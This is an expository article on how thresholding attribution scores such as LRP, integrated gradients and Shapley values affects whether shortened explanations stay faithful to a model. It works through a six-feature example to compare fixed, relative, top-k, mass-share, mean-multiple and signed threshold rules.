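# Thresholding relevance scores: how many input features an explanation can drop and stay faithful to the model

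## Relevance scores, and why explanations are cut short

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a trained machine-learning model. The model takes an input made up of many *features*, such as the pixels or regions of an image, the words of a text, the columns of a table, or the nodes or edges of a graph. It returns a number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a boat. The attribution method then gives each feature a *relevance score*, which estimates how much that feature contributed to the model's output. Many papers call this score an attribution.

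Few readers see all the relevance scores. Before an explanation reaches them, someone sets a *threshold*, the minimum score a feature needs to stay in the explanation, and drops every feature that scores below it. A long document might be left with a dozen highlighted words, which the reader takes for the reasons behind the prediction. Whether the reader is right depends on how the model would behave without the dropped words.

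### What the scores mean

A positive relevance score means that the feature pushed the model's output towards a given prediction, and a negative score means that it pushed the output away. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* shows these scores as heatmaps of tissue images, on a scale from -1 to 1, with red pixels supporting the class and blue pixels contradicting it. The sign always refers to one particular output. For a text classifier, *What is relevant in a text document?* describes a separate set of scores for each class, so the same word can count for one class and against another.

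Some methods produce scores without a positive or negative sign, so they cannot distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Sensitivity analysis, for example, scores a feature by the squared gradient of the output, which measures how strongly a tiny change in the feature would affect the output and is never negative. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, add that these scores explain a variation in the output rather than the output itself.

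A worse defect for thresholding is that gradients can give a relevance score of zero to a feature the model depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function with one feature that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the model's only feature gets a score of zero and any positive threshold removes it.

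Three widely used methods divide up the output instead, so that the scores add up to a known total.

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP splits a neural network's output among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the split layer by layer back to the input. Each split preserves the total, so the relevance scores of the input features sum to the model's output.

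Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, starts from a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any evidence, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from there to the real input $x$ and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the reference.

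Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. To score input features, the method reveals them to the model one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages that change over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from a base value, the model's average output when no features are known. The base value plus all the scores equals the actual output. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

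One equation covers all three methods:

$$f(x) = R_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} R_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of features and $R_0$ is the base value, which is zero for LRP and $f(x')$ for integrated gradients.

Different sets of scores can add up to the same correct total. Sundararajan and his co-authors give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 when the input moves from a reference of zero for both features to $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase to $x_1$, which sets the minimum, while the Shapley calculation gives each feature one half. They call preferring either answer somewhat subjective, but the choice affects which features are kept. A threshold of 0.6 would keep $x_1$ under integrated gradients and neither feature under Shapley values.

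### Why people cut the list

The most obvious reason to cut an explanation short is its length. An image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer, includes reports of clinical trials that average 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody can read 4,761 scores and understand why the model gave its answer. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers define the qualities of explanations, treats complexity as the mental effort an explanation requires, and cites user studies in which that effort significantly affected how useful the explanation was.

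Sometimes the format limits how many features an explanation can include. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for writing such notices. The procedure groups related features into factors, computes a Shapley contribution for each factor by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest contributions. The notice omits the other factors, though they may also have affected the decision.

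People also cut explanations short because many scores can be close to zero. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give a score of exactly zero to any feature the model does not depend on, and dropping such a feature loses nothing. But small scores can add up. A thousand pixels with a score of 0.002 each contribute as much as one feature with a score of 2. Subhash and her co-authors accept that scores sometimes fall into an important group and a negligible one, but in most cases they see no obvious way to turn continuous scores into a yes-or-no decision about each feature.

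Pooling, or adding scores together, shortens an explanation without dropping anything. Montavon and his co-authors describe pooling the three colour scores of a pixel, or pooling all the scores inside the box around an object and all the scores outside it. The second method leaves two numbers and has been used to measure how far a classifier depends on the object and how far on its surroundings. Pooling preserves the total, but it hides which pixels mattered and lets positive and negative scores within a group cancel. An explanation that must show which features mattered is hard to shorten without dropping some.

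### The kept set and how to test it

The *kept set* $S$ contains the features that remain after the cut. With a threshold $\tau$ on the relevance scores, it is

$$S = \{\, i : R_i \ge \tau \,\}$$

*Sparsity* is the share of features dropped, $1 - |S|/K$, where $|S|$ is the number of features kept. An explanation that keeps 10 words out of 200 has a sparsity of 0.95.

Testing whether the kept features are enough to produce the prediction requires running the model on them alone. Most models cannot take an input with missing features, so each removed feature needs a substitute, called its *baseline value*. $x_S$ denotes the input in which the features in $S$ keep their real values and all the others take their baseline values. Common baselines are black pixels for images and a vector of zeros for words. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies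 of the input, fills a missing image region with the average of its neighbours. Other methods draw baseline values from the training data.

A baseline is usually required to be uninformative, which in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) means an input for which the model's output is near zero. This requirement can be hard to meet. A black patch is a reasonable way to represent missing content in a holiday photograph, but a poor one in a scan where dark areas are themselves a finding. A baseline may also be chosen twice, once to compute the scores and again to test the kept set, and the two need not match. Subhash and colleagues warn that the choice of baseline significantly affects the test's outcome.

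Two measurements from DeYoung and colleagues have become standard. *Sufficiency* is the change in output when the model sees only the kept set:

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_S)$$

*Comprehensiveness* is the change when the kept set is what goes missing:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{S^c})$$

Here $S^c$ is the set of dropped features, and $f$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted from the full input. The name "sufficiency" can mislead newcomers, because a kept set that suffices has a sufficiency near zero, while a high comprehensiveness is good. Papers differ in the details of both formulas, and an explanation can do well on one metric and badly on the other. Suppose a film review states its verdict twice, and the explanation keeps only one of the two sentences. It does well on sufficiency because that sentence is enough to produce the prediction, but badly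 on comprehensiveness because removing the sentence changes little while the other is still there.

A *label flip* occurs when the model predicts a different class from $x_S$ than from $x$. Label flips are easy to count and explain, but they are a coarser measure because they don't capture changes in the model's output that don't cross the decision boundary.

### An example with six features

In this example, a model predicts "yes" when its output is above 0 and "no" otherwise. Its base value is -1.0, and six features contribute to one prediction. To keep the arithmetic exact, we assume that the contributions add, so setting a feature to its baseline value subtracts its relevance score from the output and changes nothing else. The threshold for relevance scores is 1.0.

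| | Full explanation | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | -1.0 | -1.0 |
| A | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| B | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| C | +0.6 | dropped |
| D | +0.5 | dropped |
| E | -0.9 | dropped |
| F | -1.5 | dropped |
| Output | +0.9 | +2.2 |
| Answer | yes | yes |

The kept set is A and B, at a sparsity of four sixths, or about 0.67. From these two features alone, the model still gives the same label, but its output is +2.2, more than twice the true +0.9. A reader would conclude that this was a clear "yes", when E and F together had lowered the output by 2.4 and left it fairly close to the boundary.

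Applied to this output, the sufficiency formula gives 0.9 - 2.2 = -1.3, which is also the sum of the four dropped scores. That holds in general for an additive model, where the error of a cut equals the total relevance it discards:

$$f(x) - f(x_S) = \sum_{i \notin S} R_i$$

The comprehensiveness of the same cut is 3.2, since removing A and B lowers the output to -2.3 and changes the answer to "no". So A and B did matter, and a check for label flips would find nothing wrong, but the explanation still misleads about how close the decision was. Most models worth explaining are not additive, and for those one has to run the model on $x_S$ to measure the error, because it can't be calculated from the relevance scores alone.

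### Shorter explanations and truer ones

Dropping more features shortens an explanation but can make it less faithful to the model. Faithfulness need not fall steadily with each feature dropped, because discarded positive and negative scores can offset each other. However, a very short list has to leave out something the model used.

How much faithfulness is lost by cutting an explanation short varies a great deal with the material. DeYoung and colleagues ranked tokens by their LIME scores and measured sufficiency over a series of cuts that kept at most half the tokens. On film reviews, which average 774 tokens, the probability of the predicted class fell by 0.09 on average. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, it fell by 0.39. Randomly chosen tokens did worse on both, with falls of 0.33 and 0.49, so the ranking helped,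 though much less on the sentence pairs. The likely reason is that a long review repeats its opinion, while a pair of sentences with 16 tokens in total has few redundant words.

The right balance also depends on who is reading. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list on which every item is real. The scientist will read a longer list and can weed out a few spurious items, but loses more if the cut removes a real one. Credit notices are short by design, yet Shanklin and colleagues report that the official interpretation of the American rules forbids lenders to omit any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

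### Cutting an explanation is different from retraining

The cut changes what the reader sees, and the tests change the model's input, but neither changes the model's weights. Removing features from the dataset and retraining, by contrast, produces a different model.

Retraining a model without some features is easy to confuse with hiding those features from an existing model, because both are called feature removal. Lundberg and Lee describe an older technique, Shapley regression values, that trains a separate model for every subset of the features and compares the models' predictions. Later sampling methods avoid this retraining by using a single model and filling in the missing features. ROAR, a test of explanations, deletes the top-ranked features and retrains the model before measuring the loss in accuracy. DeYoung and colleagues note that their measures reuse the existing model instead,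 and Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model itself.

Suppose a credit model depends heavily on income and ignores a job-title column that carries almost the same information. Setting income to its baseline value changes the output sharply. If we instead delete the income column and retrain, the new model can learn to use job titles and perform about as well as before. Its performance shows that the data contained a substitute for income, but not whether the original model used income when it rejected an applicant.

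An input with half its features at baseline values may be unlike any input in the training data, and Sundararajan and his co-authors caution that the model's output can drop for that reason alone. Retraining the model on such inputs avoids this problem, but the retrained model's behaviour is weak evidence about the model that made the original prediction.

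## Rules for deciding where to cut

The threshold of 1.0 in the six-feature example was arbitrary. There are several rules for choosing a threshold, and they can keep different features from the same scores.

Most rules rank features by magnitude and ignore the sign, so a feature that strongly opposed the prediction can stay in the explanation. Some researchers instead set a separate threshold for each sign. In the example, the magnitudes from largest to smallest are A 2.0, F 1.5, B 1.2, E 0.9, C 0.6 and D 0.5. Their sum is 6.7 and their mean is about 1.12.

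### A fixed value

The simplest rule keeps every feature whose magnitude reaches a set number:

$$S = \{\, i : |R_i| \ge \tau \,\}$$

With $\tau = 1.0$, the kept set is A, F and B. From those three features the model outputs +0.7, much closer to the true +0.9 than the +2.2 it gave from A and B alone.

If the scores divide up the model's output, a fixed threshold $\tau$ always means that a feature stays if its share of the output is at least $\tau$. The explanation can then keep any number of features, from none to all of them.

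The right threshold depends on the scale of the scores, which changes for reasons unrelated to importance, such as the unit of the output. If the output is a probability, no Shapley value can exceed 1, because revealing one feature can't change a probability by more than 1. A threshold of 1.0 would then drop practically every feature, though it might suit the same model if its output were in log-odds.

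The scale of the scores also depends on how finely the input is divided. LRP preserves the total, so doubling an image's width and height spreads the same total over four times as many pixels and cuts the average score to a quarter. Scale varies between methods too. Squared gradients have no natural upper limit, while some methods only produce weights between 0 and 1, so a threshold that works for one method is little guide to the right threshold for another.

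### Rules that adapt to the scores

One way to remove the dependence on scale is to set the threshold at a fraction $c$ of the largest magnitude:

$$S = \{\, i : |R_i| \ge c \cdot \max_j |R_j| \,\}$$

Setting the threshold at half the maximum score gives 1.0 in the example, so this rule also keeps A, F and B. Multiplying every score by ten would not change which features it keeps. But the threshold depends on a single feature. If A's score rose from 2.0 to 3.2, the threshold would rise to 1.6, and the explanation would lose B and F even though their scores had not changed. In an image, one noisy pixel could have the same effect. The rule also never returns an empty explanation, even when every score is tiny.

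The top-k rule keeps the $k$ features with the largest magnitudes, and its percentile version keeps a set percentage of features instead of a set number. Keeping three features, or the top 50%, again gives A, F and B. This rule fixes the sparsity, which is useful for comparing attribution methods because each explanation then has the same number of features. But it uses only the ranking of the scores, so with $k = 3$ it keeps the third feature and drops the fourth whether their magnitudes differ by 0.3 or 0.0003.

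Cutting at a fixed percentage also produces explanations of very different lengths. The top 10% of a 774-token film review is 77 tokens, while the top 10% of a 16-token sentence pair is one or two. One precaution is to report results at several percentages. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing attention layers from language models affects their explanations, takes the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of features by LIME score and compares each set with the words people had marked as relevant. The proportion of selected words that matched the human marks hardly changed with the percentage, apart from isolated cases. This stability isn't evidence about fidelity, and the paper warns that explanations may stay plausible to humans while becoming less faithful to the model.

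A third option is to fix the share of the total magnitude that the explanation must hold. The kept set is the smallest one that satisfies

$$\sum_{i \in S} |R_i| \;\ge\; \rho \sum_{i=1}^{K} |R_i|$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the scores of the kept features must sum to at least 6.03 out of the total of 6.7. The four largest scores sum to 5.6, so the rule adds C and keeps five features. The explanation gets longer as the scores become more even.

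Unlike the others, this rule limits how much a cut can change the output of an additive model. The change can't exceed the total magnitude dropped, so keeping 90% of the magnitude limits it to 10% of the total, or 0.67 here. The output was 0.9 above the boundary, so no cut that keeps 90% of this explanation's magnitude could flip the label. The limit isn't guaranteed for non-additive models.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use a 90% share to select patterns inside a language model, Gemma-2-2B, rather than input features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's internal activations as a large set of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers score each pattern by its effect on the model's next-word loss, keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score,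 retrain the autoencoder around that set, and repeat. They ran seven cycles, and 197 patterns were selected in both of the last two. They needed a rule that could keep a different number of patterns each cycle because nobody knew beforehand how many were useful.

The last rule in common use sets the threshold at a multiple of the mean magnitude:

$$S = \Big\{\, i : |R_i| \ge \frac{c}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} |R_j| \,\Big\}$$

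Massi (2026) uses $c = 1.20$ in *IMEX*, a method for explaining predictions on tabular data. The method scores a feature by removing it, measuring the absolute change in the prediction, and dividing by the sum of these changes over all $N$ features. The threshold is 1.20 times a "baseline" of $1/N$, the score every feature would have if all were equally important. This baseline is the mean score, since the scores sum to 1, and is unrelated to the baseline value that replaces a removed feature.

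In the six-feature example, a threshold of 1.2 times the mean is 1.34, which keeps only A and F. With just those two features, the model outputs -0.5 and its answer changes from "yes" to "no". A multiplier of 1.0 would also have kept B, and the answer would still have been "yes". Massi describes the 20% margin as a trade-off between sensitivity and selectivity rather than the result of optimisation, and leaves a systematic study of other values to later work.

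Because of the multiplier, each kept feature must hold at least $1.2/N$ of the total, so the rule can never keep more than five sixths of the features. If all the features are equally important, it keeps none of them, even though the model may need every one.

The threshold can also affect a comparison between methods. Massi applied the same cut to IMEX and to INVASE, a neural network that selects features separately for each input, and checked both against the known structure of synthetic data. Three columns were truly relevant to one target, a shopper's spending on promotions. INVASE had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) of 1 for one column and 0 for the other two, while IMEX scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on all three. A method that concentrates its scores on one feature tends to leave the others below any multiple of the mean, so part of this difference may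 come from the threshold.

Features that barely matter affect these rules very differently. Suppose we add 100 of them to the example, half with a score of +0.05 and half with -0.05. Their scores cancel, so the model's output is still +0.9.

| Rule | Kept from the six features | Output from the kept set | Kept after adding 100 weak features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value of 1.0 | A, F, B | +0.7 | A, F, B |
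| Half the largest | A, F, B | +0.7 | A, F, B |
| Top 50% | A, F, B | +0.7 | all six and 47 weak ones |
| 90% share | A, F, B, E, C | +0.4 | all six and 77 weak ones |
| 1.2 times the mean | A, F | -0.5 | all six |

The weak features add 5.0 to the total magnitude, and reaching the 90% share now requires keeping most of that 5.0. They also lower the mean from 1.12 to 0.11, so the mean rule, which was the strictest of the five, now keeps every feature of appreciable size. This matters for images and long documents, where most features are weak.

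The table also shows a longer explanation that is less accurate than a shorter one. Keeping five features gives an output of +0.4 and keeping three gives +0.7, because the scores of C, D and E nearly cancel.

### Normalising the scores first

Many people rescale the scores before they apply a fixed cutoff, which makes the cutoff look universal. Dividing by the largest magnitude and cutting at 0.5 is the same as the half-the-maximum rule. Other rescalings give different rules.

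Min-max normalisation sends the smallest magnitude to 0 and the largest to 1:

$$m_i = \frac{|R_i| - \min_j |R_j|}{\max_j |R_j| - \min_j |R_j|}$$

In the example, a cut at 0.5 now corresponds to an original magnitude of 1.25, so B falls just below it and only A and F remain. The feature with the smallest magnitude always gets a normalised score of 0, so any positive threshold drops it, even if it was almost as large as the rest. Applying the formula to the signed scores is worse. Those scores range from -1.5 to +2.0, so a feature with no relevance gets a normalised score of 0.43. A cut at 0.5 keeps A, B, C and D and drops both features that counted against the prediction.

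A z-score measures how many standard deviations a magnitude lies above the mean. The standard deviation in the example is 0.52, so a cut at one standard deviation keeps only A, and a cut at zero keeps A, F and B. The largest possible z-score among $K$ values is $\sqrt{K-1}$, or 2.24 for six features, so a cut at three standard deviations would always return an empty explanation. Top-k is the only rule here that none of these rescalings can affect, because they preserve the order of the magnitudes.

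Results from graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items, show how much a normalised cut can vary between methods. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) compared explainers on Cora, a citation network of scientific papers. Several explainers return a *soft mask*, which gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, but some of the tests needed a *hard mask*, which keeps or drops each feature. Funke, Khosla and colleagues converted the soft masks in two ways, by keeping the top 30% or 50% of the weights and by normalising the weights and keeping everything above 0.01.

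They measured the size of an explanation by its entropy, which for a hard mask is the natural logarithm of the number of features kept. On one of their models, masks from an explainer called GNNExplainer had an entropy of 6.57 under the 50% rule and 7.27 under the normalised cut, which used a threshold of 0.01. The difference is about the logarithm of 2, so the normalised cut kept twice as many features as the 50% rule, which is all or nearly all of the features. For masks made from gradients, on the same data and model, the normalised cut gave an entropy of 4.58, so it kept only about 7% of the features.

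The 50% rule may have kept more features than necessary in the gradient masks. Funke and colleagues also measured how often the model kept its prediction when random values replaced everything outside the explanation, and found 0.89 under both rules. But the normalised cut kept more of the neighbouring papers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping features.

### One threshold for all inputs, or one for each

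One rule uses a fixed value as the threshold for every input. The other rules use one setting for all inputs, such as half the maximum score, but the resulting threshold depends on each input's scores.

Suppose a second input to the six-feature model has scores one tenth as large. The output is -0.81, a clear "no" that comes almost entirely from the base value of -1.0. A fixed threshold of 1.0 keeps no features, which is accurate, but few readers would find an empty explanation useful. A threshold of half the maximum score keeps A, F and B, as it did for the first input, and the explanation looks just as substantial.

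The rules also differ in whether they let readers compare explanations. A cutoff at half the maximum hides E in the first explanation, where its magnitude is 0.9, but shows B in the second, where its magnitude is 0.12. A reader of both would wrongly conclude that E mattered less in the first case than B did in the second. A fixed cutoff is therefore better for comparing cases, provided that the model, the method and the division into features stay the same. A relative cutoff is better when each reader sees only one explanation and wants its main factors. With either rule, showing the scores next to the features would remove much of the confusion.

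Researchers can also fit the threshold, or the parameter that determines it, on held-out examples. This gives them a basis for the value they choose, but they must still decide whether to use the same value for every input.

### A threshold in units of the prediction

All of these rules require a number that few users could justify. A doctor has no view on whether 1.2 times the mean is better than 1.5 times, but may well have one on whether a change in risk from 20% to 19% matters. INSITE, a method that Suermondt developed in the early 1990s, starts from that kind of judgement. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) reviews and extends it.

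A Bayesian network is a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The features are the observed facts $E$ about a patient, and the prediction is the probability of a target $T$, such as a bleeding disorder. The network can work with missing facts, so removing one needs no baseline value. The impact of a fact $e_i$ is the distance $D$ between the prediction with all the facts and the prediction without that one:

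$$\text{Im}(e_i) = D\big(P(T \mid E),\; P(T \mid E \setminus e_i)\big)$$

The user then names a range of predictions that are close enough to the actual one to make no difference. The edge of this range, $G$, lies some proportion $\alpha$ of the way back from the prediction to the prior, which is the prediction with no facts at all:

$$G = P(T \mid E) - \alpha\,\big(P(T \mid E) - P(T)\big)$$

The score threshold is the distance from the prediction to that edge, $\theta = D(P(T \mid E), G)$, and a fact stays in the explanation if its impact is at least $\theta$.

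Kyrimi and colleagues give an example with six facts, a prior of 0.097 and a prediction of 0.20. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the edge is at about 0.149, so the smallest fall that matters is about five percentage points. They measure changes with the Hellinger distance, which gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1, and get a threshold of about 0.048. (The paper gives 0.48, but its own formula yields a tenth of that, and no fact in the example would pass 0.48.) Three facts stay, because removing them one at a time would change the prediction to 0.11, 0.26 or 0.27. A fourth narrowly misses the threshold, because removing it lowers the prediction only to 0.15.

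With INSITE, people can argue about the threshold in terms they understand. But Kyrimi and colleagues point out that users may have to choose a new range for each query, which is hard under time pressure or when the target is a continuous quantity. Their version therefore chooses for the user, working down a list of values for $\alpha$, from 0.5 to 0.001, and stopping once at least half of the facts qualify. That is convenient in an emergency department, but it loses most of INSITE's appeal. The threshold now depends on the number of facts, much as in a percentile rule, and nobody has said that the resulting change in risk is too small to matter.

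Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten cases to test the automatic version. In 71% of the 160 responses, the explanation contained at least half of the facts the clinician named as significant. The measure didn't penalize extra facts, so a looser threshold could have raised the figure but not lowered it. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the cut was in the right place.

INSITE also applies its threshold to one fact at a time. Several facts can each have an effect within the range of indifference, yet dropping them all can move the prediction well outside it. A user who wants the combined effect to stay within the range has to test the kept facts together.

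### Pruning inside the network

Cuts normally come after the attribution method has finished. *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that makes cuts while relevance is still being propagated back to the input.

This method applies LRP from the output backwards and prunes neurons along the way. At each layer, it computes every neuron's relevance, sorts the neurons, and removes the weakest ones that together hold no more than a share $p$ of the layer's relevance. It treats positive and negative relevance separately to keep strong opposing evidence. It then redistributes the removed relevance among the remaining neurons before moving to the next layer. The simpler variant does this by scaling up the remaining neurons' relevance by a common factor of about $1/(1-p)$. The other sets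 the removed neurons' activations to zero and repeats the LRP step for that layer. Neither variant prunes at the last step, to the input features, because that would be ordinary thresholding.

Pruning hidden neurons can rank features differently from a cut at the input. Suppose two neurons in the first hidden layer have relevance of 0.9 and 0.1. The strong neuron passes 0.85 to feature X and 0.05 to feature Y, and the weak neuron passes 0.02 to X and 0.08 to Z. Ordinary LRP gives X 0.87, Z 0.08 and Y 0.05, so any threshold that keeps Y must also keep Z. With $p = 0.1$, the pruned version removes the weak neuron and scales up the strong one, so X gets 0.944, Y gets 0.056 and Z gets nothing. Y now ranks above Z because Z's relevance came only through the weak neuron.

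Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues tested pruning on synthetic genome sequences, where they knew which stretches of DNA determined the answer. Pruning kept some positions inside those stretches even though their original scores were lower than the noise elsewhere. The pruned scores still add up to the model's output because the method redistributes relevance, whereas an ordinary cut loses whatever relevance it drops. The matching sum doesn't mean that the model would give the same output from the remaining features.

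Pruning relevance leaves the model unchanged, and the neurons dropped from the explanation can differ between inputs. Other work uses relevance scores to shrink the model, which changes it for every later input. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) removes the network units with the least relevance, and *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (Shukla and Tapas, 2026) switches off the lowest-scoring 5% of layers in object detectors.

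Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues tried values of $p$ from 0 to 0.95 on photographs, using two standard image classifiers. Relevance became much more concentrated even when $p$ was below 0.2, and more of it fell on the object in the picture. At higher values, the share on the object began to fall again as pruning reached features that mattered. To test faithfulness, they removed features in order of their scores and measured how quickly the model's output dropped. Most settings did slightly worse than ordinary LRP. The output dropped about as steeply at first, and the difference came mainly from lower-ranked features, which pruning had left with little or no relevance to order them by.

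The method still requires someone to choose $p$. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues expect the best value to differ between inputs, and they offer an alternative that stops pruning a layer when the gain in sparsity per unit of relevance removed falls below a set minimum. They suggest 1 as a natural minimum but leave open how to find the best setting.

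## One threshold or two for positive and negative scores

In the six-feature example, applying a threshold of 1.0 to the signed scores kept A and B. Applying it to the magnitudes also kept F, which opposed the prediction. Both ways of applying the threshold are special cases of one rule.

### A separate threshold for each sign

The general rule has a threshold $t_+$ for features that supported the prediction and a threshold $t_-$ for features that opposed it:

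$$S = \{\, i : R_i \ge t_+ \ \text{ or } \ R_i \le -t_- \,\}$$

Both thresholds are positive numbers. If $t_-$ is infinite, no opposing feature can qualify, and the rule becomes a positive-only cut. This suits a reader who asks "what supported this?" A notice explaining a credit refusal is an example, because it has to name what counted towards the refusal and can leave out what counted in the applicant's favour. (Some statistical methods still use the negative scores in the background, to estimate how many of the positive selections are false.)

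If $t_+ = t_- = t$, the rule reduces to the absolute-value cut $|R_i| \ge t$. This suits a reader who wants to know what decided the model's output. For example, a doctor reviewing a diagnosis needs to see the test result that counted most strongly against it as well as the results that supported it, since a mistake in any of them could change the diagnosis.

Unequal thresholds make sense when one side matters more. A hospital that uses a model to help decide which patients can go home may want to see even weak evidence against discharge, and would then set $t_-$ low. They also make sense when a method gives systematically smaller scores to one sign. In the six-feature example, different pairs of thresholds give these results:

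| $t_+$ | $t_-$ | Kept set | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | infinite | A, B | +2.2 | yes |
| 0.5 | infinite | A, B, C, D | +3.3 | yes |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | A, B, F | +0.7 | yes |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | A, B, E, F | -0.2 | no |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | A, B, C, D, F | +1.8 | yes |

Lowering $t_-$ from 1.0 to 0.8 adds E, a feature the model did use, and flips the label. For an additive model, the error of a cut is the support it drops minus the opposition it drops. The equal cut at 1.0 has a small error because it drops 1.1 of support (C and D) and 0.9 of opposition (E), which nearly cancel. The same thresholds could give a much larger error on another input.

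Top-k and percentile cuts need care because people apply them to signed scores as well as to magnitudes. A top-k cut on signed scores keeps only features with positive scores until those run out, then adds features with negative scores from weakest to strongest. Keeping the top five of the six features this way drops only F, which has the second-largest magnitude.

### The six features in two orders

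Lowering a threshold adds features to the explanation one at a time. The order depends on whether the threshold applies to magnitudes or to signed scores, and the model's output changes very differently in each case. With no features, the output is the base value of -1.0 and the answer is "no".

| Features kept | Added by absolute value | Output | Answer | Added from most positive | Output | Answer |
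|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (+2.0) | +1.0 | yes | A (+2.0) | +1.0 | yes |
| 2 | F (-1.5) | -0.5 | no | B (+1.2) | +2.2 | yes |
| 3 | B (+1.2) | +0.7 | yes | C (+0.6) | +2.8 | yes |
| 4 | E (-0.9) | -0.2 | no | D (+0.5) | +3.3 | yes |
| 5 | C (+0.6) | +0.4 | yes | E (-0.9) | +2.4 | yes |
| 6 | D (+0.5) | +0.9 | yes | F (-1.5) | +0.9 | yes |

When features are added in order of absolute value, the label flips back and forth and is wrong for two of the six explanations. In the signed order, the label is right from the first feature onwards, but the output climbs to +3.3, more than three and a half times its true value, before the opposing features bring it back down. The average error over the six steps is 0.55 by absolute value and 1.2 in the signed order.

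Someone would therefore prefer the signed order when checking only for label flips, and usually the absolute-value order when checking the output. But the absolute-value order doesn't guarantee a close output. With two features, it gives -0.5, an error of 1.4.

The order also matters in the insertion test, a common way to judge relevance scores. The test adds features in ranked order, and a quick rise in the output counts as a good result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes the test with features ranked by magnitude, while *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) ranks them from the highest signed score to the lowest. In the example, the same scores give an average output over the six steps of 0.38 when ranked by magnitude and 2.1 when ranked by signed score. The signed order does better on the test even though it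 overstates the prediction.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) also ranks features by sign, but it measures the area between the curve and the straight line connecting its endpoints. For an additive model, that line is the average curve when features are ordered randomly. A large area is then good evidence that the ranking is right, but the partial explanations can still be inaccurate.

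### Why a recovered label stays recovered

The steady label in the signed order is a general property of additive models with two classes. Suppose the model answers "yes" when its output is above 0, and that it does so for the full input. Sort the scores so that $R_{(1)} \ge R_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge R_{(K)}$, and let $F_k$ be the output from the first $k$ features:

$$F_k = R_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{(i)}, \qquad F_K = f(x) > 0$$

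Let $p$ be the number of positive scores. The running total $F_k$ rises until $k = p$ and never rises after that. Suppose the label is correct after $m$ features, so $F_m > 0$, and take any $k > m$.

- If $k \le p$, every feature added since step $m$ had a positive score, so $F_k > F_m > 0$.
- If $k > p$, none of the features still to come has a positive score, so the total can only stay level or fall on its way to $F_K$. Hence $F_k \ge F_K > 0$.

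Either way, the answer is still "yes". For a prediction of "no", the same proof works if we reverse all the signs, so that a positive score means support for "no".

Keeping the top $k$ features in the signed order also produces the highest output possible with $k$ features. If some set of $k$ features is enough to recover the label, the top $k$ are too, so the signed order gives the shortest explanation that preserves the label.

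That makes it a poor test of whether the model favoured the class. We can do the same for "no", the answer the model rejected. Features F and E supported it, and the output from those two alone is -3.4, which is a more confident answer than the "yes" ever was. A positive-only explanation can therefore look sufficient for either answer to the same input.

The proof fails when features interact, because the effect of adding a feature then depends on which others are present. Suppose a model outputs -0.5 with no features, and feature X adds 2. Y or Z alone subtracts 2, but the two together add 2. The Shapley values are 2 for X and 1 each for Y and Z, so every score is positive. The output is +1.5 with X, -0.5 with X and Y, and +3.5 with all three, so adding X recovers the label, adding Y changes it and adding Z recovers it again, even though no feature has a negative score.

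It can also fail for an additive model with separate outputs for its classes. The label then depends on which output is largest, and a feature that raises the predicted class's output may raise another class's output by more.

### Where negative scores come from

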